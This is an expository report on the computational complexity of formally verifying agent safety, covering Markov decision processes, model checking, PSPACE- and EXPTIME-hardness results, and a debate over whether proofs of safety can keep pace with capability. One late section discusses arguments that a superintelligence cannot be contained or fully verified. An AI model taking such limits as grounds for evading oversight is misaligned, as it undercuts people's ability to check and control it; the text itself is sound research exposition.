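# Computational complexity limits on verifying the safety of highly capable agents

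## What it means to verify an agent, and how difficulty is measured

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, rather than relying on tests that may not be representative. Computer scientists developed it for programs, and later for microchips and communication protocols. It can also be applied to an agent, which is any system that chooses actions over time, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks on a computer network. The requirement is usually that the agent never causes a particular harm.

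Checking such a requirement is a computation that takes time and memory. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much of each a computation needs, includes theorems showing that these checks need a great deal when the agent's world is large but its description is short. Writers on AI safety disagree about what follows, and the disagreement depends on a few definitions. Some conclude that proofs of safety must fall further and further behind as agents become more capable. Others reply that engineers can mostly avoid the cases the theorems cover.

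One reason to want proofs is that testing can't always cover every case. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, observed that processes running at once can interleave in too many orders to test them all. The paper divides requirements into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The robot never hits anyone" is a safety property, while "the robot eventually delivers the crate" is a liveness property. This sense of "safety" is much narrower than the everyday one and covers only harms that someone has managed to write down.

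### A warehouse robot

As an example, suppose a robot fetches crates from one aisle of a warehouse. Three yes-or-no variables describe its situation: whether the robot is in the aisle (if not, it is at the dock), whether a worker is in the aisle, and whether the aisle's gate is locked. A state is one complete setting of the variables, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The robot has four actions: go (between dock and aisle), lock, unlock and wait. The go action works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If the gate is unlocked when a step begins, a worker outside walks in during that step with probability 0.2. A worker who is already inside leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, whether or not the gate is locked.

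These ingredients make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting under chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state (say, one point per crate) and a transition function t(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the robot is at the dock, the aisle is empty and the gate is open, then "go" puts the robot and the worker in the aisle together with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) notes that this is a feature of the model, not of the world. If the worker's movements depend on what happened two steps ago, the modeller adds variables to record it, which makes the model larger.

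A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A careful policy locks the gate if it is open, waits if the gate is locked and a worker is inside, and goes if the gate is locked and the aisle is empty. The safety property is that the robot and worker are never in the aisle together, which forbids two of the eight states, one with the gate open and one with it locked.

We can check whether the careful policy satisfies the property by listing every state it can reach. The search starts with the robot at the dock, the aisle empty and the gate open, then adds every state that can follow from those already listed until no new ones appear. It finds four states: the starting state, the robot at the dock with the gate locked and a worker in the aisle, the same with the aisle empty, and the robot alone in the aisle with the gate locked. None of them is forbidden, so the policy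 is safe however long it runs. This kind of search is called model checking, which Clarke describes in *Model Checking* as "an intelligent, exhaustive search". When the property fails, the search also produces a counterexample, a step-by-step trace of the failure.

Every added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and a real warehouse needs many variables to describe its aisles, workers, gates and batteries. Forty variables give 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that checked a million states a second would take about 13 days to examine them all. With sixty variables, it would take about 36,500 years. This growth is known as the state explosion, which Clarke calls the main disadvantage of model checking.

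An explicit representation of an MDP lists every state and gives, for each action, a table with a row and a column per state. With forty variables there are about a trillion states, and each table has 2⁸⁰ entries, roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is far too many to write down. A succinct representation gives only the variables and the rules by which each action changes them. The eight-state warehouse took a paragraph to describe, and a forty-variable version might take a few pages. *Computational Approaches for Stochastic Shortest Path on Succinct MDPs* (Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues, 2018) represents an MDP as a short program with a single loop.

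The type of description matters because complexity theorists measure time against the length of the input. A search that looks at each state and each transition once takes time roughly proportional to the length of an explicit description, which counts as fast. The same search takes exponential time when measured against a succinct description of the same warehouse. If an agent's surroundings have more than a few dozen independent features, the description has to be succinct, because an explicit one would not fit in a computer.

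### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Is this agent safe?" can stand for several different computational problems.

One question is reachability, or whether some combination of actions and chance events can lead to a forbidden state. In the warehouse it can, because the robot might "go" while the gate is open. If no forbidden state were reachable, every policy would be safe, and nobody would need to know anything about the agent's internals. An engineer could make the forbidden state unreachable with an interlock that disables "go" unless the gate is locked and the aisle is empty, and disables "unlock" while the robot is in the aisle.

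A different problem is whether one fixed policy avoids the forbidden states. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make, so only chance determines what happens. The careful policy passes, but one that goes whenever the aisle looks empty, without locking the gate, fails because a worker can walk in during the same step. Checking a "never" property requires knowing only which probabilities are zero, while checking a looser requirement, such as harm with probability below one in a million, requires their actual values. Boutilier and colleagues include the looser kind in their criteria for a good plan, which must reach the goal with sufficient probability while avoiding "disastrous" states with near certainty.

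Another question is whether any safe policy exists. In the warehouse this is too easy on its own, because a robot that waits at the dock forever harms no one. The useful version therefore also requires the robot to fetch crates, without ever meeting a worker. Such a policy exists if the gate has a lock but not otherwise, because without the lock every trip into the aisle carries some risk. A related question is whether a given policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more reward. Both questions concern the full set of possible policies. With eight states and four actions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 policies that pick one action per state. With forty variables, the number of policies has about 660 billion digits.

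Evaluating one plan can be much easier than searching all possible plans for the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, describes a toy example of building a sand castle with two actions, digging and building. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. One short calculation shows that the plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. Finding the best three-step sequence requires comparing all eight, and the best is "build, build, build", which succeeds with probability of about 0.578. The example concerns reaching a goal, but the same mathematics applies to reaching states that an agent should avoid.

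### The complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit on time or memory, where the limit is a function of the input length n. The classes here contain yes-or-no problems.

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat P as a rough stand-in for "fast". Reachability in an explicitly listed MDP is in P.

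NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example, from complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given the names can confirm the friendships by looking up 44,850 pairs. The textbook NP problem is 3-SAT, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes as the prototype from which all the others derive. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

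coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short certificate. Safety over a limited number of steps belongs here. Suppose someone claims that no accident can happen in the forty-variable warehouse within the first hundred steps. If the claim is false, a record of the hundred steps leading to an accident refutes it, and the record is easy to check. If the claim is true, there is no obvious short document that proves it. Showing that a system is unsafe takes one bad run, and showing that it is safe means accounting for all of them.

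Without a limit on the number of steps, the bad run may be too long to write down. A warehouse whose variables move through their settings like the digits of an odometer could take a trillion steps to reach its one forbidden state. But if the policy is fixed and nothing happens by chance, a checker needs little memory to follow the run. It stores only the current state (40 bits) and a step counter (about 40 more), and it can stop after 2⁴⁰ steps because by then the run must have repeated a state. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved this way, with memory polynomial in n and no limit on time. When the run involves chance or choice, a cleverer search still needs only polynomial memory.

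EXPTIME, also written EXP, allows time exponential in a polynomial of n. That is enough time to list all the states of a succinct MDP and work on that list directly.

Reductions connect the complexity classes to verification. Problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time procedure translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. For example, 3-SAT reduces to reachability. Given a 3-SAT formula with n variables, the corresponding warehouse has n light switches, one for each variable. All start off, and the robot may flip any of them. A state is forbidden if its switch settings make the formula true. The robot can reach every combination of settings, so it can reach a forbidden state exactly when the formula has a solution. The description of this warehouse is barely longer than the formula. A fast reachability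 checker for succinct descriptions would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The switches show that succinct reachability is NP-hard, and it is in fact PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists can be EXPTIME-complete.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXPTIME. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the last inclusion holds because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, so it cannot run for longer than exponential time without repeating one.

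Along this chain, mathematicians have proved only that P differs from EXPTIME. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states roughly that machines with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. At least one pair of neighboring classes from P to EXPTIME must therefore differ, but nobody has proved which. Nor has anyone proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though both are widely believed. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the algebraic separation proved in November 2026 gives no technique for these classes. Lusena and colleagues call a PSPACE-hard problem "apparently" intractable and an EXPTIME-hard one "certainly" intractable.

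### What a hardness theorem rules out

A verifier takes a description of a system and either certifies it as safe or declines to. The verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete problems in complexity theory.) Soundness protects people, whereas a lack of completeness wastes good designs but is not dangerous in the same way.

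A verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed on every input. One that rejects everything is sound and fast, one that approves everything is complete and fast, and one that uses exhaustive search is sound and complete. A hardness theorem rules out a verifier that has all three on every input. This holds unconditionally if the problem is EXPTIME-hard, and unless P equals PSPACE if the problem is PSPACE-hard.

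Because an algorithm must handle every input, hardness is defined by the worst case. It describes how the computation needed for the most difficult inputs of each size grows as the size increases. It doesn't establish how hard any one robot is to verify, or that hard inputs are common. Writing about computing in general, Fortnow says in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), "Unless you go looking for hard problems, you'll rarely hit one you can't solve." Whether that holds for the safety of capable agents is a separate and harder question.

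Giving up completeness can be a small loss. One verifier for the warehouse reads through a policy's rules once and certifies the policy if every "go" rule applies only when the gate is locked and the aisle is empty, and no "unlock" rule applies while the robot is in the aisle. This check is fast, and it is sound because whenever a robot that meets these conditions is in the aisle, the gate is locked and nobody else is inside. The verifier certifies the careful policy. Suppose the designer then adds an emergency rule that sends the robot back to the dock immediately if a worker appears beside it. The amended policy is just as safe, since the emergency never arises, but the verifier rejects it because the new "go" rule applies with a worker in the aisle. The designer can delete the rule or use a slower verifier that works out which states can actually occur.

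## The hardness theorems for planning and Markov decision processes

Reachability is PSPACE-complete for succinctly described worlds, and deciding whether a good enough policy exists can be EXPTIME-complete. Theorists prove such results by constructing worlds that carry out computations, so that predicting what happens in the world is as hard as predicting the result of the computation. The constructions also show which features make a world hard to check.

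### A short description with a very long run

A row of n switches, all initially off, can work like a binary counter. Each switch has an action that is available only when that switch is off and every switch to its right is on. The action turns the switch on and turns off all the switches to its right. With three switches, writing 1 for "on", the states run 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111. In every state but the last, the only available action is the one for the rightmost switch that is off, so the shortest plan for turning on all n switches has 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

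The description needs only n actions with at most n conditions each. For 64 switches it fits on a few pages, but the plan has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps and would take an agent about 585 years at a billion steps a second. No world with n yes-or-no variables needs a longer plan than the n switches do, because a plan of 2ⁿ or more steps must pass through some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan with the same result (Bylander, 1994, *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*).

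Suppose the state with every switch on is forbidden. An accident 585 years away may not worry anyone, but with 40 switches the same agent reaches the forbidden state in about 18 minutes, and a tester who watches each run for ten minutes will never see it. Someone who reads the rules could still predict the accident at once, because the pattern is obvious. So the counter proves that the shortest dangerous run can be exponentially long, but not that predicting it is hard. To show that prediction is hard, the proof needs worlds with no obvious pattern.

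### Planning rules that imitate a computer

Bylander's theorem is about STRIPS, a language that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970 for planning a robot's actions. In its simplest version, a world is deterministic and consists of conditions that are true or false and operators that change them. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any sequence of operators leads from the initial state to the goal. Replacing the goal with a forbidden state gives the reachability question from the warehouse example.

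Bylander shows that the problem is in PSPACE by describing a search that uses very little memory. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state A to state B, the search tries every halfway state C. For each one, it checks whether a plan of at most N/2 steps leads from A to C and another leads from C to B. It splits each of these checks in the same way until the plans are one step long. With 40 variables there are about 40 levels of splitting, and the search stores only a few states at each level, which takes less than a kilobyte in total. In the worst case it makes roughly 10⁴⁹⁴ checks. A practical checker would use more memory to save time, but membership in PSPACE depends only on memory.

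The hardness half of the proof encodes a Turing machine, the theorists' standard model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares that each hold a symbol, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states with rules for what to do next. Bylander writes in(i, x) for "square i holds symbol x" and at(i, q) for "the head is at square i and the machine is in state q". A third kind of condition, do(i, q, x), marks a step in progress. Suppose that in state q, reading x, the machine should write y, move right and enter state q′. Three operators produce this step:

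- If at(i, q) and in(i, x) hold, make do(i, q, x) true and at(i, q) false.
- If do(i, q, x) and in(i, x) hold, make in(i, y) true and in(i, x) false.
- If do(i, q, x) and in(i, y) hold, make at(i+1, q′) true and do(i, q, x) false.

Each operator becomes available only after the one before it, so the agent can only run the machine. The last operator makes the condition "accept" true if the machine halts with the answer yes. A machine with ten states, three symbols and a thousand squares of tape needs about 90,000 operators but has about 10⁴⁸¹ possible configurations.

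A plan for reaching "accept" exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Because the machine can be chosen to solve any problem in PSPACE, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-hard. If "accept" is the forbidden condition, checking safety means deciding whether the machine accepts, so that is PSPACE-hard too.

The operators above are very simple, with at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Bylander found that only severe restrictions make planning easier. If operators can make conditions true but never false, a plan needs no more steps than there are conditions, and the problem is only NP-complete. It becomes polynomial if operators have no preconditions, or if they have only positive preconditions and a single postcondition. Bylander says that interesting domains fall outside these easier cases because they need operators with several preconditions and with both positive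 and negative postconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies operators with one precondition and one effect. Planning with them is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP.

### Why a short description raises the complexity

If someone lists every state and transition, reachability is an easy search through a graph. In the 1980s Hana Galperin and Avi Wigderson, followed by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, found that the complexity of graph problems typically rises by an exponential when a small circuit describes the graph instead. Problems that are complete for P tend to become complete for EXPTIME, and NP-complete problems for the exponential-time version of NP.

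This happens because the hard instances of a problem usually encode the record of a computation. The record has one entry for each square of memory at each time step, and the same rule determines every entry from its neighbours at the step before. This regularity lets a circuit of size roughly n describe a record with 2ⁿ time steps without listing its entries. Anyone who could quickly solve the problem from the circuit could therefore quickly predict the outcome of an exponentially long computation.

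The increase arises partly because complexity is measured relative to input length, and the explicit version of a world is a much longer input. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. Ten short rules describe this world completely, but the explicit version has 2¹⁰ states and about 10.5 million transition probabilities.

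Describing the world succinctly does not always raise the complexity. Littman and colleagues studied plans that leave the order of some steps open. Deciding whether such a plan's average chance of success, over all permitted orders, exceeds a threshold falls in the same complexity class whether the world is described explicitly or succinctly.

### Adding chance

Value iteration, the standard way to find the best policy in an explicit MDP, works backwards from the end of the run. Suppose the warehouse robot is at the dock, the aisle is empty, the gate is open, and the robot must get into the aisle within a limited number of steps without meeting a worker. With one step left, its best action is "go", which succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With two steps left, it can try "go" at once and again if it is still at the dock, which succeeds with probability about 0.787. Or it can lock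 the gate first. The aisle stays empty during that step with probability 0.8, and "go" then succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise a worker has come in, and "go" succeeds only if the worker leaves during the same step, with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Locking the gate first therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81, so it is the better choice with two steps left.

In general, let pₙ(s) be the best achievable probability of success from state s with n steps left. It is 1 in goal states and 0 in forbidden ones, and elsewhere

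pₙ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ t(s, a, s′) · pₙ₋₁(s′).

A computer fills in these values for all states with one step left, then two, and so on. Each round takes one pass through the transition table. For rewards, the formula also includes the current action's reward and usually a factor that discounts later rewards.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, observe that methods like this one and linear programming solve explicit MDPs in polynomial time. They also prove that the problem is P-complete, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up much, although it can when the MDP is deterministic.

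*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proves that deciding whether a succinct MDP has a good enough policy is EXPTIME-complete. The result holds for any of the common notations, because Littman also shows that one can translate between them with only a polynomial increase in length.

A construction that Lusena and colleagues use for a related theorem shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It begins with a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are fixed 0s and 1s. The agent starts at the output gate and walks backwards towards the inputs. At an OR gate it chooses which of the gate's two inputs to follow, while at an AND gate a coin flip decides. (If the circuit has NOT gates, one more variable records whether the agent has passed an odd number of them, in which case AND and OR swap roles, as do 0 and 1.) The agent is forbidden to end at a 0. If the circuit's output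 is 1, the agent can avoid this by always staying on gates with value 1, because an OR gate with value 1 has at least one input with value 1 to choose, and an AND gate with value 1 has two. If the output is 0, then under any policy some series of coin flips leads the agent to a 0. A safe policy therefore exists exactly when the circuit's output is 1.

The world has one state per gate, and computing the output of an explicitly listed circuit is P-complete. For the succinct version, Lusena and colleagues start from a small circuit that describes a much larger one by taking a gate's number and returning that gate's type and neighbours. Forty-bit gate numbers are enough for a circuit with a trillion gates, and the corresponding MDP has only 43 variables. Computing the output of a circuit described this way is EXPTIME-complete, so deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-hard. Exponential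 time is also enough to decide this, by writing out all the states and working backwards through them.

Actions in STRIPS planning have no random effects, so a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal is enough to show that a plan exists. In the circuit walk, the agent's choices alternate with chance events, and it needs a good response to everything that might happen. When plans take polynomially many steps, a search can explore these possibilities one branch at a time and reuse its memory, which is why Littman finds that the problem is only PSPACE-complete in that case. When a run is exponentially long, even one branch is too long to store in polynomial memory.

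### Checking a policy and finding one

The debate about verifying AI depends largely on the difference between checking an existing policy and finding one. Littman and colleagues prove that checking a fixed policy with a compact description is PSPACE-complete. In their hardness proof, the world has a single action, "compute", which advances a memory-bounded machine by one step, and the policy repeats that action until the machine accepts. All the difficulty comes from the world, so even a simple agent can be very hard to check if its surroundings behave in a complicated enough way.

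For short runs, the difficulty depends on the requirement. Showing that a forbidden state has probability zero is a coNP problem. Showing that the probability is above or below some threshold is complete for PP, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possibilities satisfy a condition. PP lies between NP and PSPACE. Littman and colleagues prove the completeness result with an action that sets n variables at random and tests a logical formula on them. The action succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when most assignments make the formula true. Liberatore obtains the same result for policies written as circuits.

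The table lists these results and those for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. "Short" means that the number of steps is polynomial in the length of the description, and "good enough" means that the probability of success or the expected reward exceeds a threshold.

| Question | Length of run | Agent observes | Explicit description | Succinct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a fixed policy good enough? | Short | All or part | In P | PP-complete |
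| Is a fixed policy good enough? | Unbounded | All or part | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a good enough policy exist? | Short | All | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a good enough policy exist? | Unbounded | All | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does a good enough policy exist? | Short | Part | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a good enough policy exist? | Unbounded | Part | Undecidable | Undecidable |
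| Does a good enough policy of limited size exist? | Short | All or part | NP-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete |
| Does a good enough policy of limited size exist? | Unbounded | All or part | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For unbounded runs in succinct worlds, finding a policy is provably hard even if P equals PSPACE, whereas checking a fixed policy would then be easy. This difference matters little in practice, because every known method for either problem takes exponential time on the worst inputs.

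Proving that a policy is optimal is more like finding a policy than checking one, because the proof must show that no other policy does better. An engineer who needs to know that a robot will not hit anyone does not need to prove that its policy is optimal.

Requirements can also be more complicated than "never". Engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot returns to the dock and stays there until someone resets it". In 1995, Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis determined the complexity of checking such requirements for explicitly listed systems. The time grows polynomially with the number of states, but the length of the formula matters much more. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a fixed policy. If the policy still has to be chosen, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, in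 which the exponent is itself exponential. The checker has to turn the formula into a machine that follows the run and tracks what must still happen to satisfy the formula. This machine needs only two states for a plain "never" requirement, but it can need a doubly exponential number for more complicated formulas.

### Agents that see only part of the world

A robot with a camera on one side doesn't know everything about its state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such an agent by adding to an MDP a rule for what the agent observes in each state. The best action can now depend on everything the agent has observed so far, because earlier observations are evidence about what it can't see.

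Finding a policy is much harder when the agent can't fully observe the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps, even when the states are listed explicitly. It is NP-complete for an agent with no observations, since a policy is then just a list of actions. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) classified many variants of the problem in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, and the hardest are complete for exponential space (EXPSPACE).

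Littman and colleagues list EXPSPACE for succinct POMDPs with polynomially many steps, but that class is right for runs of exponential length. With polynomially many steps, a search can go through the possible sequences of actions and observations one at a time, adding up the probabilities of the hidden states consistent with each. This takes only polynomial memory, so the table in this report lists PSPACE.

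If there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve the problem, however much time and memory it has. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999, and according to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* their result covers all the main ways of scoring a policy. It holds even when the states are listed explicitly. The proof relies on an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a given threshold. An agent that acts without observing anything faces the same problem, because choosing its sequence of actions is like choosing the string.

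This result depends on the threshold. If harm must have probability zero, the exact probabilities don't matter, and the agent needs to track only which states it might be in. There are finitely many sets of states, so an algorithm can examine them all, although n variables give up to 2^(2ⁿ) sets.

None of this changes how hard it is to check a fixed policy with limited memory. The verifier has access to the whole model even if the agent doesn't. It treats the agent's sensors and memory as additional parts of the system, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

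### Settling for nearly the best

Lusena and colleagues prove that planning in succinct MDPs is hard in the worst case even when a near-optimal policy would be enough, as it usually is in engineering. Finding a policy whose expected reward is within any fixed constant of the best is EXPTIME-hard.

Their proof uses the circuit walk with enormous rewards. An agent that ends at a 1 receives a reward so large that even a tiny risk of ending at a 0 lowers the expected reward by more than the permitted error. For a trillion-gate circuit, the reward has about a trillion binary digits. The description of the MDP contains only a method for computing any one of these digits.

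Rewards like this are unnecessary if the run can last indefinitely. Whenever the walk ends at a 1, a series of coin flips can decide what happens next. If every flip comes up heads, the agent has succeeded, and otherwise it returns to the output gate and starts again. A binary counter like the one at the start can count an exponentially long series of flips. If the series is long enough, an agent that runs any risk of ending at a 0 will almost certainly do so before it succeeds. The best possible chance of success is then either 1 or very close to 0, so even a rough estimate reveals the circuit's output.

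With partial observation, approximation is hard even when the states are listed explicitly. Lusena and colleagues consider policies that choose an action from the current observation alone. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed percentage of the best one, or even one that is better than average. They stress that these results concern guarantees, and that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many instances.

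An explicit MDP can also be hard to solve when it runs for a very large number of steps, even though that number is short to write in binary. A billion steps, for example, takes only 30 bits to specify. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, prove that deciding which action is best at the start of such a run is EXPTIME-complete when the number of steps is in binary, which settled a question that had been open since 1987. One obstacle is that the values computed along the way can need more and more bits. If a value halves at every step, writing it exactly after a billion steps takes about a billion bits. Evaluating a fixed policy needs only polynomial memory.

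This theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the time is exponential only in the number of bits needed to write the number of steps. Planning a million steps ahead takes a million passes through the transition table, which is little work if the table is small, but "a million" takes only 20 bits to write. The theorem is also about finding the exact best action, even though the difference between two actions may be far too small to matter.

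### Optimal policies with no short description

In a succinct world, a table that lists an action for every state is exponentially long. Many policies have much shorter descriptions, like the three rules of the careful policy in the warehouse. Liberatore concluded that there are almost certainly some succinct worlds where the optimal policy has no such short description.

The proof uses a game in which the optimal policy has to solve 3-SAT. The environment randomly generates a logical formula with n variables. The agent declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the environment then assigns each variable a random truth value. If the agent declared "unsatisfiable", it receives 2 points either way. If it declared "satisfiable", it receives 2ⁿ⁺¹ points when the random values make the formula true and 1 point when they don't. With three variables there are eight possible assignments.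 If just one of them makes the formula true, declaring "satisfiable" is worth 1/8 × 16 + 7/8 × 1 = 2.875 points on average, more than the 2 points for declaring "unsatisfiable". If none does, it is worth 1 point. The optimal policy therefore declares "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The rules of this game depend only on the number of variables, because the formula appears during play. A compact optimal policy would therefore be a small circuit that solves every 3-SAT problem of a given size. If such circuits existed for all sizes, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists don't expect this. Liberatore's result also covers any other polynomial-size data structure from which an agent could quickly read off its next action, so a long period of preparation doesn't help.

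The EXPTIME theorem means something different for someone who builds agents, because no agent that fits in a computer can follow a policy too large to store. Littman and colleagues trace the hardness of finding a policy to worlds where the only good enough policies are huge. They argue that it is "simply not very important" to know whether such a policy exists, since nobody could write it down. If the search covers only policies of limited size, deciding whether a good enough one exists is PSPACE-complete, as is checking a given policy. An algorithm can check the candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory. For short runs the problem is complete for NPᴾᴾ, which means guessing a policy and then solving a PP problem to check it. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports the same classes when the agent observes only part of the world, with PP for evaluating a small policy and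 NPᴾᴾ for finding the best one.

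## The view that verification cannot keep pace with capability

Several writers on AI safety argue that proofs of safety will fall behind as agents become more capable. A more capable agent can do more things in more situations, so a verifier has more to rule out. It can also cause more damage, so people will accept only a smaller chance of failure. Verification therefore needs more computation to meet a stricter standard, and eventually it needs more than anyone has.

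In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) objected to words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" in discussions of general artificial intelligence, because no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it obeys a given set of rules. Yampolskiy (2016) proposed in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that the more capable an entity is, the less likely it is that anyone can predict, control or verify it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) added that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake.

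Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, quantifies the argument with the F-N curve, a risk-analysis tool that sets the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill N people. A typical curve has the form F × Nᵅ ≤ k, with α at least 1. If α is 1 and society tolerates an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years, it tolerates one that kills a million only once in 100 million years. Yao concludes that the acceptable error rate approaches zero as capability grows. Strictly, this requires the possible damage to grow without limit. If deaths cannot exceed the present world population of about eight billion, the same curve allows an accident that kills everyone once in 800 billion years. That limit is extremely strict but above zero, and Yao's hardness proof depends on the difference between a tiny error rate and a rate of zero.

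Yao also has an argument that does not depend on how much computation verification takes. People use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write out in full, but a proof of safety needs a written rule. Jilk makes a similar point about the rule "never kill a human". No list of ways to kill can be complete, and a rule against causing death requires a definition of "cause", which raises the same problem. These objections limit which harms a proof can cover, but they do not make it harder to check for harms that someone has specified.

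*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) takes the argument furthest. It argues that the same obstacle returns whenever someone tries to avoid it, whether by limiting the agent to finite environments, rechecking it after each change to its own code, or having one AI supervise another.

### No procedure can check every agent

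Jilk models an agent that alternately acts and perceives, with a policy that maps the history so far to the next action. A set of rules sorts histories into good and bad. The rules must forbid something, and an agent that has behaved well so far must always have a permitted action, whatever it perceives. Jilk argues that it is undecidable whether an agent always follows such rules, meaning no algorithm answers the question correctly for every agent.

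The proof rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For any program M, one can write a controller that runs M while the warehouse robot waits at the dock and, if M stops, sends the robot into the aisle without checking for workers. The robot is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a verifier that worked for every controller would solve the halting problem.

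M may need unlimited memory, which no real controller has. With finite memory the question is decidable, but a controller with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion configurations, so finite memory alone makes little practical difference.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make a similar argument about containment in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating such a system, which they call infeasible both in theory and in practice.

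Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They reply that engineers can instead start with a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned, and build from these infinitely many agents that are aligned by construction. Melo and colleagues would also require every agent to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

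Requiring an agent to halt helps verification only if its inputs are also limited. Suppose a controller takes a number n as input, runs M for n steps, and sends the robot into the aisle only if M has stopped by then. This controller always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when M never stops, so checking it is as hard as deciding whether M ever stops. The proposal therefore depends mostly on its other half, building agents from proven parts.

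Gumbau Mezquita objects that safety is decidable for finite, halting machines only within one fixed environment, where checking it can still be PSPACE-hard. A general agent needs a guarantee for every finite environment it might meet, and that problem is again undecidable. The objection is fair against attempts to check a finished agent of unknown origin, but it does not apply to an agent built from proven parts, which comes with its proof. Neither side's theorems show whether such parts are enough to build a highly capable agent.

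Gumbau Mezquita also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which states that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some safe agents may therefore have no proof of safety. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws on Gödel and Turing to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI system will be unpredictable. But a verifier can certify only the agents it can prove safe. It is then sound though incomplete, and the engineer can try a different design if an agent isn't certified.

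### Checking for perfect safety

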